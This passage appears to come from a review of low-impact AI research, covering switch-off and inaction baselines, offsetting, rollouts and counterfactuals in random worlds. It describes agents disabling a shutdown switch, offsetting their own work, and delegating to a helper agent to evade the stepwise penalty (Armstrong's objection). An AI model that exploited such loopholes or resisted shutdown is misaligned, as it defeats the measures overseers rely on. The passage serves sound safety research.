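The world given $\neg X$ contains people who expected an AI and didn't get one. *Humans get different counterfactuals*, a LessWrong post that Armstrong and Levinstein cite, describes two ways they might react. They might decide that such an improbable event means their models of the world must be wrong, and start to behave erratically. Or they might be embarrassed and turn the AI on anyway.

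The first reaction is a drawback of making failure so rare. A one-in-ten fault surprises nobody, but a one-in-a-million fault might set off a long investigation. The baseline would then include that investigation, so an AI that started normally would differ from the baseline because no investigation took place.

The second reaction is worse because it puts the AI back into the baseline, so the comparison is between an AI that starts today and the same AI starting tomorrow. Suppose the staff try again the next morning in 95% of cases, and the AI follows the same drastic plan for steel whenever it runs. Given $X$, the price of steel is almost certain to double. Given $\neg X$, the probability is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.95. The difference falls from 0.95 to about 0.05, and the penalty at a weight of 10 falls from 9.5 to about 0.5. A modest plan that worked just as well would still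 score higher, but the penalty no longer outweighs the value of the task.

Armstrong and Levinstein address both problems in a footnote, without giving details. For the first, they suggest methods like those in the post. For the second, they suggest adapting earlier work on acausal trade to stop the AI from taking later attempts into account.

One could also take the phrase "never successfully turned on" literally and exclude every world in which a later attempt works. People who have built a working AI usually try again after one failed signal, so in many of the remaining worlds something else must have gone wrong, such as a laboratory fire or a government ban. The AI's impact would then include the difference between a world with a fire and one without.

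### Hiding a running AI

An AI that did nothing could still change the world because people knew it was running. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest putting it in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is active. Any visible difference between $X$ and $\neg X$ should then come from the AI's decisions and not from its existence. Proposals to "box" an AI usually aim to stop it from affecting anything outside, but in this design the penalty is supposed to do that.

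Even a boxed AI uses electricity when it runs, so its own consumption can't count towards impact. The whole county's consumption can, if the AI's share is lost in the normal variation. Another of their measures takes a large set of utility functions and calculates how much the expected value of each differs between $X$ and $\neg X$. It has to leave out any utility function that depends directly on whether the AI is on. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, fails for the same reason. It is infinite here because $X$ is certain in one distribution and impossible in the other.

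The box makes most sense for an experimental system in a laboratory, because a company whose customers write to an AI every day can hardly hide from them whether it is running.

### Who else could have sent the message?

A useful AI has to produce some output, and a coherent message from the box reveals that $X$ has happened. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people might report and discuss the fact that the AI had done something, which might affect the future of AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. If the AI can predict such effects, there may be no good value of $\mu$, because the AI would either do nothing or have a large impact.

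Armstrong and Levinstein first consider leaving the message's effects out of the penalty. If the AI sends a message $O$, the penalty compares $P(D \mid X, O)$ with $P(D \mid \neg X, O)$, so both sides assume that people receive the same message. The second probability would be undefined if nothing could send $O$ when the AI is off, just as it would be without the gas, so the designers add a device that sends random messages.

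Whatever people do because of the message's contents now happens on both sides of the comparison, so the penalty doesn't count it. The penalty would still count the AI copying itself out of the box. But it doesn't restrict the message itself, which could contain the design of something dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein call this arrangement an "unsafe output channel".

For the impact measure to reflect the contents of the AI's message, the baseline needs a better source of messages than a random device. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a human, a computer emulation of a human brain, a less intelligent AI, a chatbot, or a random selection of messages from the internet. If the AI is off, this substitute writes something on the subject, so a coherent message no longer reveals that the AI is on. But the AI then has the lowest impact if it imitates the substitute perfectly and does nothing else,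 which would make it no more useful than the substitute.

To get more out of the AI, Armstrong and Levinstein condition on a later announcement instead of on the message. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, or a random choice replaces its recommendation if it is off ($\neg X$). A year later, the designers announce $A$ if the recommended stock has done better than all the others. The probability of $A$ given $\neg X$ is 1 in 1,000. An AI that picks the winner 30% of the time makes $A$ 300 times as likely, but it incurs no penalty for this because the comparison covers only worlds in which the designers announce $A$. An AI that made its stock win by ruining the other 999 companies would still incur a penalty, because the result would not resemble a world in which a randomly chosen stock happened to do best.

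"Ensure that $A$ happens" would be a dangerous goal, since a capable AI could bring about the announcement by force or fraud. $A$ is much safer as a condition on the baseline, because given $\neg X$ there is no AI to tamper with the announcement, so it indicates a lucky pick. Armstrong and Levinstein add that $A$ should not be too improbable given $\neg X$. If the announcement were a cure for every disease, the worlds with $A$ and no AI would be very strange, and the AI's world resembling them would be little reassurance.

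Requiring low impact rules out some large benefits. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, deflecting it would have an enormous impact compared with $\neg X$, so a low-impact AI would let it hit. Armstrong and Levinstein propose using two AIs, Alice and Bob. Signal $X$ switches on Alice, and a separate signal $Y$ switches on Bob. Each AI works out one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at the asteroid. Alice's utility depends only on worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. The same is true of Bob with the roles reversed. Both AIs are almost certainly on, so the laser hits. The scheme fails if they can observe each other, because each would have to act as if the other were off while seeing that it was on.

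### Who would do the AI's work?

The substitute author is there only to make a coherent message unsurprising. But a similar question arises for any AI that people deploy because they need something done. If the AI were off, they would probably find another way to do it. A company without an AI to answer its letters might have its staff answer them, buy a rival system, or close the address.

The designers of the boxed AI can settle the question by choosing the substitute, and their choice affects what the AI can do without a penalty. Expert advice keeps the AI close to the baseline if the substitute is an expert, but takes it far from the baseline if the substitute is a simple chatbot. Outside the box, nobody chooses the substitute, so the baseline depends on a prediction of what people would have done. A company that has already dismissed its clerks might make a different prediction from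 one that hasn't.

### From an event to a policy

The switch-off baseline needs no no-op action because $\neg X$ happens before the AI's first decision. It applies even to an AI that must produce some output at every step and has no neutral output.

For the same reason, the baseline is hard to express as a policy. Given $\neg X$, the agent is never in a situation where it acts, and once switched on, it can't bring about $\neg X$ by shutting itself down. A delivery robot that shuts itself down halfway along a hospital corridor becomes an obstacle, whereas a robot that had never been turned on would still be in its cupboard.

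In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues cited Armstrong and Levinstein's definition (confusingly using $X$ for the event that the AI never turns on), but then defined inaction instead as a policy that always takes the no-op action. Turner and colleagues made the same substitution in 2019. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that switching off the agent is "not straightforward to represent as a policy" if the environment has no given no-op action. They assume that someone supplies the baseline policy and leave the choice of it to future work.

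Replacing the AI that is never switched on with one that is on but does nothing made the baseline much easier to calculate. The calculation begins from the starting state, which already contains the agent, so it needs no unreliable wire or box. It also avoids a baseline in which people wonder why the AI failed to start. The drawbacks are that the agent must have a no-op action and that the baseline now includes the agent.

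Lindner and colleagues call the two definitions slightly different, because an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. In the sushi restaurant, its presence has no such influence, since the human eats the dish whether the agent is idle or absent. The experiments of 2018 to 2020 therefore don't show how much the substitution matters.

The difference between never switching the AI on and having it do nothing can matter a great deal when people rely on it. Suppose a company receives 100 letters a day. If nobody had turned on the AI, the staff would have answered 80 of them. With the AI on, the staff leave the letters to it, so if it does nothing, nobody answers any. The table uses the difference in the number of answered letters as the deviation measure.

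| What the AI does | Letters answered | Difference from the world with the AI off | Difference from an idle AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Answers as many as the staff would have | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Answers every letter | 100 | 20 | 100 |

The AI avoids the penalty under the no-op baseline by leaving every letter unanswered. Doing so is the worst of the three options under the switch-off baseline, where the AI avoids the penalty by doing exactly what the staff would have done. The switch-off baseline seems better for judging the decision to deploy the AI, because it includes the work that the staff stopped doing. The two baselines differ more for an AI that takes over a moving car, because a human driver would otherwise have kept steering.

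### The world without the agent as a transition matrix

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, return to the idea of an absent agent and express it in a Markov decision process. They write the transition probabilities for each action $a$ as a matrix $P_a$, and add a matrix $P_\emptyset$ for the transition probabilities when nobody deploys the agent.

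$P_\emptyset$ differs from the matrix of a no-op action. In the letters example, $P_\emptyset$ could give each letter an 80% chance of an answer from the staff, while the no-op matrix would give it no chance. The agent can't select $P_\emptyset$, so the formula keeps Armstrong and Levinstein's idea that being off is not one of the agent's choices. It doesn't need their wire, because the designer directly specifies how the world behaves without the agent instead of deriving this from a small chance of failure.

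Marklund and colleagues use the matrix to judge performance, not to penalize change. The baseline value is the expected discounted reward of the world without the agent:

$$V^\emptyset = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r^*(S^\emptyset_{t+1})\right]$$

$S^\emptyset_t$ is the state after $t$ steps of $P_\emptyset$, starting from the state of the world when the agent becomes available. The reward $r^*$ represents what the designer wants, which may differ from the reward the agent receives in training. An agent is beneficial if its expected performance is above $V^\emptyset$ and detrimental if it is below. This baseline suits their purpose better than a comparison with the best possible agent, since an agent can perform far worse than the best one and still do good.

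Breaking a vase also puts an agent below the baseline value $V^\emptyset$, but it is not a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a second reference point, the orthogonal value $V^\perp$, which is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what the designer wants. The further performance falls from $V^\emptyset$ towards $V^\perp$, the more catastrophic it is.

A value comparison ignores differences that don't affect how good an outcome is, while an impact penalty can count them. If the designer considers a city with a new hospital and a city with a new school equally good, the two have equal value, but Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty might register a large difference between them. However, their penalty can be computed without specifying what people want, whereas the baseline value requires $r^*$, which designers find hard to specify.

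Their worked example shows how much the baseline value depends on $P_\emptyset$. The state is a position on a 48-by-48 grid. The designer wants it to be near one randomly placed position and away from another. The world starts fairly close to the desired position because of past human effort. If nobody deploys the agent, people continue that effort, and at each step the state stays where it is with probability 0.2 and otherwise moves one square closer to the desired position. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8. If the world stayed in its starting state forever, the value would be about 4.1. The difference of 3.7 comes from what people would go on to achieve without the agent.

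An agent with an expected performance of 6 is therefore detrimental, but it would have counted as beneficial if the designer had assumed that people would make no further progress. Marklund and colleagues want $P_\emptyset$ to reflect continued human improvement and the designer's uncertainty, but they call their exact choice "quite arbitrary" and make it only to give a concrete example.

Armstrong and Levinstein allow the designer to be unsure of $P_\emptyset$, either from not knowing how the world works or from not having had time to write the matrix down. The baseline value is then an average over the possibilities. This is a definite number, but the designer has to decide how likely each possibility is, and the definition includes no method for doing so.

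An agent can learn the results of a no-op action by trying it, as in the 2020 experiments, but it can't learn $P_\emptyset$ this way, because everything it observes after deployment happens in a world that contains the agent. Evidence about $P_\emptyset$ has to come from before deployment or from similar places without such an agent, and either may be a poor guide if people have since changed how they work.

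Marklund and colleagues mention two alternatives that would be easier to measure. One is an agent that acts at random, like the reference assistant in the bystander experiments, which they reject because its effects depend too much on the environment. Random actions would change almost nothing in the building game Minecraft, but they could be disastrous elsewhere. The other, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in a 2021 blog post, is an agent that hands every decision to a human. This baseline specifies who does the work when the agent is absent, at least where a human is available and able to do it.

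For most real deployments, $P_\emptyset$ also has to cover how people respond to the agent's absence. They might deploy the same agent a month later or buy a similar one elsewhere. If the matrix includes those responses, a harmful agent may look no worse than the baseline, because another agent would have done the same harm. Adding a matrix for the agent's absence doesn't solve this problem of a second attempt to turn on the AI.

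## Doing nothing as a policy, and the moment from which it is followed

Comparing the agent with an idle version of itself avoids the problem of a second attempt. But even if the agent has a no-op action, "doing nothing" is ambiguous until the designer specifies when the agent stops acting. Suppose a gardening robot planted a tree last year and is watering it today. If the robot had done nothing since it arrived, there would be no tree, but if it did nothing only today, the tree would be there and dry.

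### Two branching timelines

Let $s_t^{(k)}$ be the state at time $t$ if the agent acts as it really did until time $k$ and takes only no-op actions from then on. The two usual baselines differ only in the choice of $k$:

$$\text{Initial inaction:} \quad s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$$

$$\text{Stepwise inaction:} \quad s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$$

With the initial inaction baseline, the penalty at each time step compares the agent's actual state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the starting state $s_0$. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty compares the actual state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing for just the latest step, starting from its previous actual state. Everything the agent did before its last action is therefore part of the history of both states.

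With the stepwise baseline, the robot in the six-square room incurs the 5/11 penalty only once for breaking the vase. With the initial baseline, it incurs the penalty again at every later step, because the vase would still be whole if the robot had never moved. Over 20 steps, the penalties add up to about 9.1 before weighting or discounting.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

The initial baseline came first. Its repeated penalties can lead an agent to offset, which means undoing the consequences of its own earlier actions to return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. An episode lasts 20 steps, and moving around does not reduce the reward. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off the belt and then stay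 put, but the agent may collect the reward and then put the vase back.

The agent does this because the vase breaks in the baseline, so a whole vase counts as a deviation. Suppose the vase would break at step 5 if the agent did nothing, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step on which the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other. If the agent puts the vase back soon after removing it, the vase breaks at step 8.

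| What the agent does | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it off and keeps it off | 50 | 16 | 34 |
| Takes it off and puts it back | 50 | 3 | 47 |

In the experiments, whether the agent offset its work also depended on the deviation measure. The table shows the results with the initial baseline for discounted measures, which account for how long a state takes to reach, and undiscounted measures, which don't.

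| Deviation measure | Discounted | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | puts the vase back | keeps it off |
| Relative reachability, losses only | puts the vase back | keeps it off |
| Relative reachability, all changes | puts the vase back | puts the vase back |
| Attainable utility, losses only | mixed | not tested |
| Attainable utility, all changes | puts the vase back | not tested |

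A penalty on losses can discourage the agent from saving a vase. In the baseline, the vase is already broken, while an agent with a whole vase needs several steps to reach any state with a broken one. A discounted measure counts that delay as a loss, but an undiscounted measure doesn't, because the agent can still break the vase, so no state has become unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the mixed result for attainable utility to learning that probably hadn't converged.

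An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1, so here too the penalty made the agent worse. Every measure performed well with the starting-state baseline, in which the vase is whole, and with the stepwise baseline. Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar gridworld. Of their seven agents, only the two with the initial baseline put the rescued vase back on the belt.

The initial baseline also passed the sushi test when combined with undiscounted relative reachability that penalizes only losses. But this measure ignores every change that the agent could reverse. An agent that carried all the furniture in an office up to the roof would receive no penalty, as long as it could carry the furniture back down. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a designer who also wants to penalize reversible changes needs the stepwise baseline.

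### Comparing one action at a time

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline in 2019 to remove the incentive for offsetting. Once the vase is off the belt, it would stay off if the agent did nothing on the next step, so the agent gets no penalty for leaving it there and can't reduce its penalty by putting it back.

They also argue in its favour that it penalises the agent for an action's effects only once, when the agent acts, and that it never penalises the agent for doing nothing, whatever the agent did earlier. With the initial baseline, an agent that has already changed something can keep incurring penalties while it does nothing.

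Each baseline also implies an assumption about how the world came to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that the original arrangement was good. The initial baseline relies on the processes that were running at the start, and the stepwise baseline allows for people who keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does. For example, if the robot's owner builds a bench around the tree, the tree becomes part of the owner's plans, and the robot would do damage by removing it to get closer to a treeless baseline.

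Naiff and Goel (2023) make a similar argument in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field. The initial baseline encourages an agent to reverse its past impact as far as it can, regardless of the harm this might do. They consider this more dangerous the longer ago the change happened, since people may have based decisions on it.

### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline assumes the agent does nothing only on its latest step, so it includes the effects of earlier actions, even effects that haven't happened yet. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later, the vase is falling but still whole, so a measure that counts broken vases shows no difference from the baseline. By the time the vase hits the ground, doing nothing on the last step would not have saved it, so the baseline also includes the broken vase and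 the measure still shows no difference.

A measure of the agent's options can do better, because an agent that can't catch the falling vase has already lost every future in which the vase is whole. This doesn't help if the agent could still prevent the damage but doesn't. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt can take it off again until the last moment, so it has lost few options, and it is not penalized for then letting the vase break.

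The same problem explains why the agent that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch in Turner and colleagues' shutdown experiment. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which is worth 1 per step. If the agent disables the switch on the first of its two steps, the one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1, because after a single no-op the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. A comparison with being shut down would give a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

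A partial remedy is to use inaction rollouts, which simulate the future if the agent takes only no-op actions from a given state on. The designer runs one rollout from the state the agent has reached and another from the stepwise baseline state, then compares the two futures. In the shutdown example, the agent stays on in only one of them. If the agent has put a vase on a belt, the vase breaks in only one of them.

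Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later time, which takes little computation but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later times, giving less weight to distant ones. If $V_x(s)$ is the value of state $s$ for goal $x$, the rollout value is

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

and the penalty compares $RV_x(s'_t)$ with $RV_x(s_t)$ instead of comparing the values of the two present states.

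For example, let the value be 1 while the agent could still have a whole vase and 0 once the vase is broken, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the vase never goes on the belt, the rollout value is 1. If the agent puts it on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The deviation when the agent puts the vase on the belt is therefore 0.81, whereas it would be 0 without rollouts.

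### The open door

Rollouts let the stepwise baseline penalize the start of a delayed effect, but they don't give the agent a reason to prevent that effect afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in 2020 with an agent that has to open a door to go from a house to a store. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside the house. The agent can prevent this by closing the door, which takes one extra action.

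Suppose a broken vase gives a deviation of 1. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The agent opens the door. If it did nothing from then on, the wind would break the vase. If it had stayed inside with the door shut, the vase would be whole. The deviation is 1.
2. If the agent now walks to the store, the vase breaks. It would also break if the agent stood outside and did nothing, so the deviation is 0.
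3. If the agent closes the door instead, the vase stays whole, although it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A measure of losses gives 0, but a measure of all changes gives another 1.
4. After closing the door, the agent walks to the store. The vase would be whole either way, so the deviation is 0.

Under the initial baseline, the agent stays in the house with the door shut, so the vase is always whole. The result differs only if the agent leaves the door open.

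| | Stepwise, losses only | Stepwise, all changes | Initial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door open | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Closes the door | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Under the stepwise baseline, closing the door never reduces the penalty, and it delays the reward for reaching the store. A larger penalty weight may keep the agent at home, but no weight makes closing the door better than leaving it open.

Part of the problem is that the rollout assumes the agent will do nothing after opening the door. Lindner and colleagues object to this assumption in general. They point out that an agent could jump but couldn't plan its landing in the rollout, so the penalty would reflect a fall the agent was never going to have. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead, while keeping the no-op policy for the baseline.

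In the door example, this would work for a measure of losses. An agent whose policy is to close the door would get no penalty for opening it, and one whose policy is to leave it open would still get a penalty of 1. A measure of all changes would give both agents a total penalty of 1, since closing the door would count as a change. The penalty for an action would also keep changing during training, because it would depend on a policy that the agent is still learning.

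### Which effects should the agent undo?

Closing the door is also offsetting, because it undoes the agent's earlier action of opening it. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for all offsetting, including the kind that prevents damage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore reconsidered their preference for it, and in 2020 they recommended the initial baseline because it reliably gives the agent a reason to prevent delayed side effects.

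Lindner and colleagues divide offsetting into desirable and undesirable according to what the agent undoes. Opening the door is a means of getting to the store, so the agent should undo its effects. In the belt example, the unbroken vase is a consequence of completing the task, and probably the reason for the task, so the agent should not undo it. Designers tend to reward the event that signals completion, such as taking the vase off the belt, because they can't assign a reward to every consequence. The consequences then have a reward of zero, which a penalty can easily outweigh.

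Krakovna and colleagues propose keeping the initial baseline but rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, not just once. In the belt example with a penalty of 1 per step, suppose the agent received 3 for every step with the vase off the belt. Even after the time when the vase would have broken in the baseline, the agent would gain a net 2 per step by keeping it off, so it would have no reason to put it back. With a reward of 0.5 per step, it would lose a net 0.5 per step and still have a reason to put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues think it reasonable to rely on the reward here, since the designer already has to specify what the agent should achieve.

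Lindner and colleagues have three objections:

- The states that follow completion can have side effects of their own. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work might also be large enough to make it ignore those side effects.
- Some tasks have no state that marks them as complete. An agent that keeps a warehouse in order earns its reward bit by bit for as long as it works.
- An agent that continues to earn rewards after completing its task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

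The last objection is a problem for a method meant to make agents safer. In the belt example, an agent switched off at step 10 would lose the rewards for the remaining steps, whereas an agent that had already received its 50 would lose nothing. A penalty on all changes might outweigh this incentive, but the designer would also have to keep it small enough for the reward to outweigh the penalty for keeping the vase.

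Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline, and sketch one that uses a causal graph of how the agent's actions affect its environment. The agent would have to leave alone any consequence of reaching its goal, but could undo anything else. This gives the right answer in both examples. The vase on the belt survives because the agent completed its task, while the vase in the house breaks because of the open door, not because the agent reached the store. But someone has to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues don't know how to extend the idea to tasks without a distinct goal. The rule might also protect too much. If the rescued vase ended up where people trip over it, the agent would have to leave it there, because that would also be a consequence of the task.

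A simpler compromise restarts the comparison at intervals. Naiff and Goel consider an agent that chooses a policy for the next $\tau$ steps and compares the result with taking $\tau$ no-op actions from the current state. This is the stepwise baseline without rollouts when $\tau = 1$, and the initial baseline when $\tau$ covers the whole episode. With an intermediate $\tau$, the agent has a reason to close the door behind it but not to remove a tree it planted last year. It may still undo useful work within an interval, though Naiff and Goel think this may not be too bad if the interval is short. The comparison also misses any damage that appears after the interval ends, so the designer needs some idea of how long side effects take to appear.

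Designers may also restart the comparison without meaning to. If a robot's episode begins each morning, even the initial baseline includes whatever the robot broke the day before.

The stepwise form is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* adopted it in 2025 for the same reasons as Turner and colleagues, because it penalizes an action only once and never penalizes inaction. The paper compares each action with a single no-op, without rollouts. In its gridworlds, an agent can smash vats, some of which contain a trapped person. A vat breaks as soon as the agent smashes it, and the trapped person doesn't move, so these experiments don't test the baseline's weakness with delayed effects.

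### Handing the work to a second agent

Stuart Armstrong, the co-author of the switch-off baseline, objected that an agent could escape the stepwise penalty by delegating. In the LessWrong post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, he considers an agent that builds a second agent with the same goal and from then on takes only no-op actions. At every later step, the first agent's actual action is the no-op, so in a deterministic world the actual state and the baseline state are identical:

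$$s_t = s_t^{(t-1)} \quad \Rightarrow \quad d(s_t; s'_t) = 0$$

This holds for any deviation measure, since the distance between a state and itself is 0. The second agent can do anything to earn the reward, as long as the first can keep doing nothing. If the second agent breaks every vase in the building, the vases are broken in both of the states being compared.

The initial baseline doesn't fail in this way, because there would be no second agent if the first had never acted. Everything the second agent does to the world then counts as a deviation if the measure describes the world itself, as Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of coarse descriptions does. Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the first agent can achieve, so they may not capture the second agent's abilities. According to Naiff and Goel, building a second agent doesn't get around a rule against losing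 abilities, but it can get around a rule against gaining them. They add that the helper could also be a human whom the first agent has persuaded to act for it.

In the comments on Armstrong's post, another participant replied that the objection is about delayed effects, which the stepwise baseline never handles without rollouts. With rollouts, the designer compares a future that contains the second agent with one that doesn't, so the first agent is penalized for the predicted difference when it builds the second. This works only if the second agent's actions affect the measure. If an auxiliary goal requires the first agent itself to press a button, the second agent may change a great deal elsewhere without affecting that goal. The participant suggested choosing auxiliary goals that any second agent would affect, such as reaching any state other than the one before its creation.

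Armstrong accepted that rollouts change the situation, since they amount to an initial inaction baseline that starts when the first agent builds the second. But he argued that this weakens the restriction on power. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to press a red button, and the penalty discourages the first agent from becoming better able to press it. The first agent then has a reason not to learn to teleport, because teleporting would let it reach any button. The second agent only has to avoid pressing the button, so it can learn to teleport.

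In comments on the post, Armstrong also questions whether the penalty for building the second agent is large enough to matter. The designer has to set the weight low enough for the agent to do something useful, and building a helper that then acts very precisely might incur a smaller penalty than almost any useful action the agent could take itself. Suppose that doing a job directly takes 20 actions with a deviation of 0.5 each, for a total of 10, and that building a helper to do it has a total deviation of 4. The agent then prefers to build the helper at any weight, because the weight multiplies both totals equally.

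The other participant agreed that the size of the penalty matters, and added a reason why delegating might benefit the agent. With rollouts, an agent can incur penalties repeatedly for actions that only prevent an accident, such as each turn of the wheel that keeps a car on a winding road. Once a second agent is driving, the first can do nothing and avoid those penalties.

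## Comparison with a counterfactual when the world is random or chaotic

The designer may not have a single baseline state even after choosing a default and when the agent starts following it. If the world contains chance, the same default can lead to several results, and the designer must also decide which of them to compare with the actual result.

### A visitor who sometimes breaks the vase

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) consider an agent in a room with a vase. The agent's default is to stay put. In 10% of cases, a human walks in and knocks the vase over. In the other 90%, the vase stays whole unless the agent breaks it. The designer wants the agent to leave the human alone in the first case and the vase alone in the second.

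Suppose a whole vase has value 1, a broken one has value 0, and the deviation measure counts only losses. The average value under the default is 0.9. The table compares each outcome with that average and with the outcome the default would have led to in the same case.

| What happens | Deviation from the average | Deviation from the same case |
|---|---|---|
| The human comes and breaks the vase | 0.9 | 0 |
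| The human comes and the agent stops them | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody comes and the vase stays whole | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody comes and the agent breaks the vase | 0.9 | 1 |

With the average, the agent receives the same penalty for the human's accident as for its own. It can avoid the penalty for the human's accident by stopping the human, so it has an incentive to interfere even though the baseline is inaction.

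Drawing one default outcome at random doesn't help. The 2020 algorithm draws the next baseline state independently of the next actual state. An agent that stands still is then penalized whenever the human comes in the actual world but not in the simulated one, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The agent can again avoid this penalty by stopping the human.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to hold the random seed fixed. A seed is the number from which a computer program generates its apparently random events, so a second run with the same seed can repeat them. If the human comes in the actual world, the human also comes in the baseline. Under their refined definition, an interference incentive exists if some policy earns more auxiliary reward than the default for a given seed. Fixing the seed makes the world deterministic, and their earlier proof covers deterministic worlds.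 But they say it is unclear how to fix the seed outside a simulator.

### Why data can't replace the seed

Real events have no random seed to reuse, and records of what usually happens can't substitute for one. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) use structural causal models to explain why in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. Such a model calculates the next state from the current state, the action and a random input that works like a seed. Many models can have the same transition probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened.

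For example, suppose the vase breaks with probability 0.1 whether the robot stands still or walks across the room. The robot walks, and the vase breaks. Let the random input be a number between 0 and 1, and suppose that if the robot walks, the vase breaks when this number is below 0.1.

- If standing still also leads to a broken vase when the number is below 0.1, the vase would certainly have broken anyway.
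- If standing still leads to a broken vase when the number is above 0.9, the vase would certainly have survived.
- If the result of standing still depends on a second, independent number, the vase would have broken with probability 0.1.

All three models fit the same records, however many the robot collects. But the robot should get no penalty under the first model and the full penalty under the second.

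Lally and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest probability that any compatible model allows. Here the range is from 0 to 1, and they note that such uninformative ranges are common without further assumptions. One of their assumptions is that a different action changes the outcome only if it makes some other outcome relatively more likely. Both actions here have the same probabilities, so this assumption implies that the vase would have broken anyway. That could be wrong, because the walking robot may scare the human away and then knock over the vase itself just as often as the human would have.

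Their bounds also allow for errors in transition probabilities estimated from limited data. In treating sepsis, for instance, they use the bounds to find the fewest changes to past actions that would have led to a better outcome, rather than to penalize side effects.

### Averaging on both sides

A designer can avoid this question by comparing what to expect after the action with what to expect after doing nothing. Both *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* do this with the difference

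$$Q_g(s, a) - Q_g(s, \varnothing)$$

where $Q_g(s, a)$ is the discounted reward that the agent can expect on goal $g$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the no-op. The agent can learn these values without simulating a baseline state. If it stands still, the difference is 0 whether or not the human comes, so it gets no penalty for the human's accident.

However, averages can hide harm. The robot that prevents the human's accidents but causes equally many of its own leaves the chance of a broken vase at 0.1, so the difference is 0. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a similar concern by subtracting a multiple of an action's harm rate from its outcome, where harm is measured relative to a reference action. For example, surgery may cause complications in early-stage patients that a less invasive treatment would not.

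*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines side effects for agents that work with software in terms of designated external components, such as financial ledgers and databases. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities of a component's next state compared with a no-op, unless the agent can freely and immediately reverse the change.

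### An election decided at breakfast

A fixed seed works for the vase because the agent's actions don't affect whether the human comes. But in a chaotic world, small differences grow until almost everything later depends on them. A robot that crosses a room moves some air, and the weather weeks later may be different. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that anything an AI does or doesn't do changes how particles are arranged, and the differences compound.

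In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. Partly because the breakfast included apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins by that one vote. If the random seed is held fixed, the breakfast has an enormous impact, because Bob would otherwise have won. Armstrong and Levinstein think it should count as low impact, since many minor events could have swung such a close election.

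Armstrong and Levinstein therefore ask what one could have predicted beforehand. If the AI can't predict whose chances the apricots will improve, its estimate of Alice's chances is the same with or without the breakfast. If it predicts that apricots will raise her chances from 50% to 80%, serving them makes a difference of 0.3. They see the AI's limited foresight as an advantage because it helps separate inadvertent effects from deliberate ones.

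### Dividing worlds into cells

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty compares coarse descriptions of the world, which they get by grouping worlds that differ only in details. They call this coarse-graining. They describe each world by a huge number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same values belong to the same cell. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only estimates how likely each cell is.

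The penalty is the largest difference in the probability of any cell $c$ between $X$, where the AI starts, and $\neg X$, where it stays off:

$$R = \max_c |P(c \mid X) - P(c \mid \neg X)|$$

With the election winner as the only variable, there are two cells.

| | Alice wins | Bob wins | Largest difference from the AI being off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is off | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| The AI makes breakfast | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.001 |
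| The AI rigs the count | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.490 |

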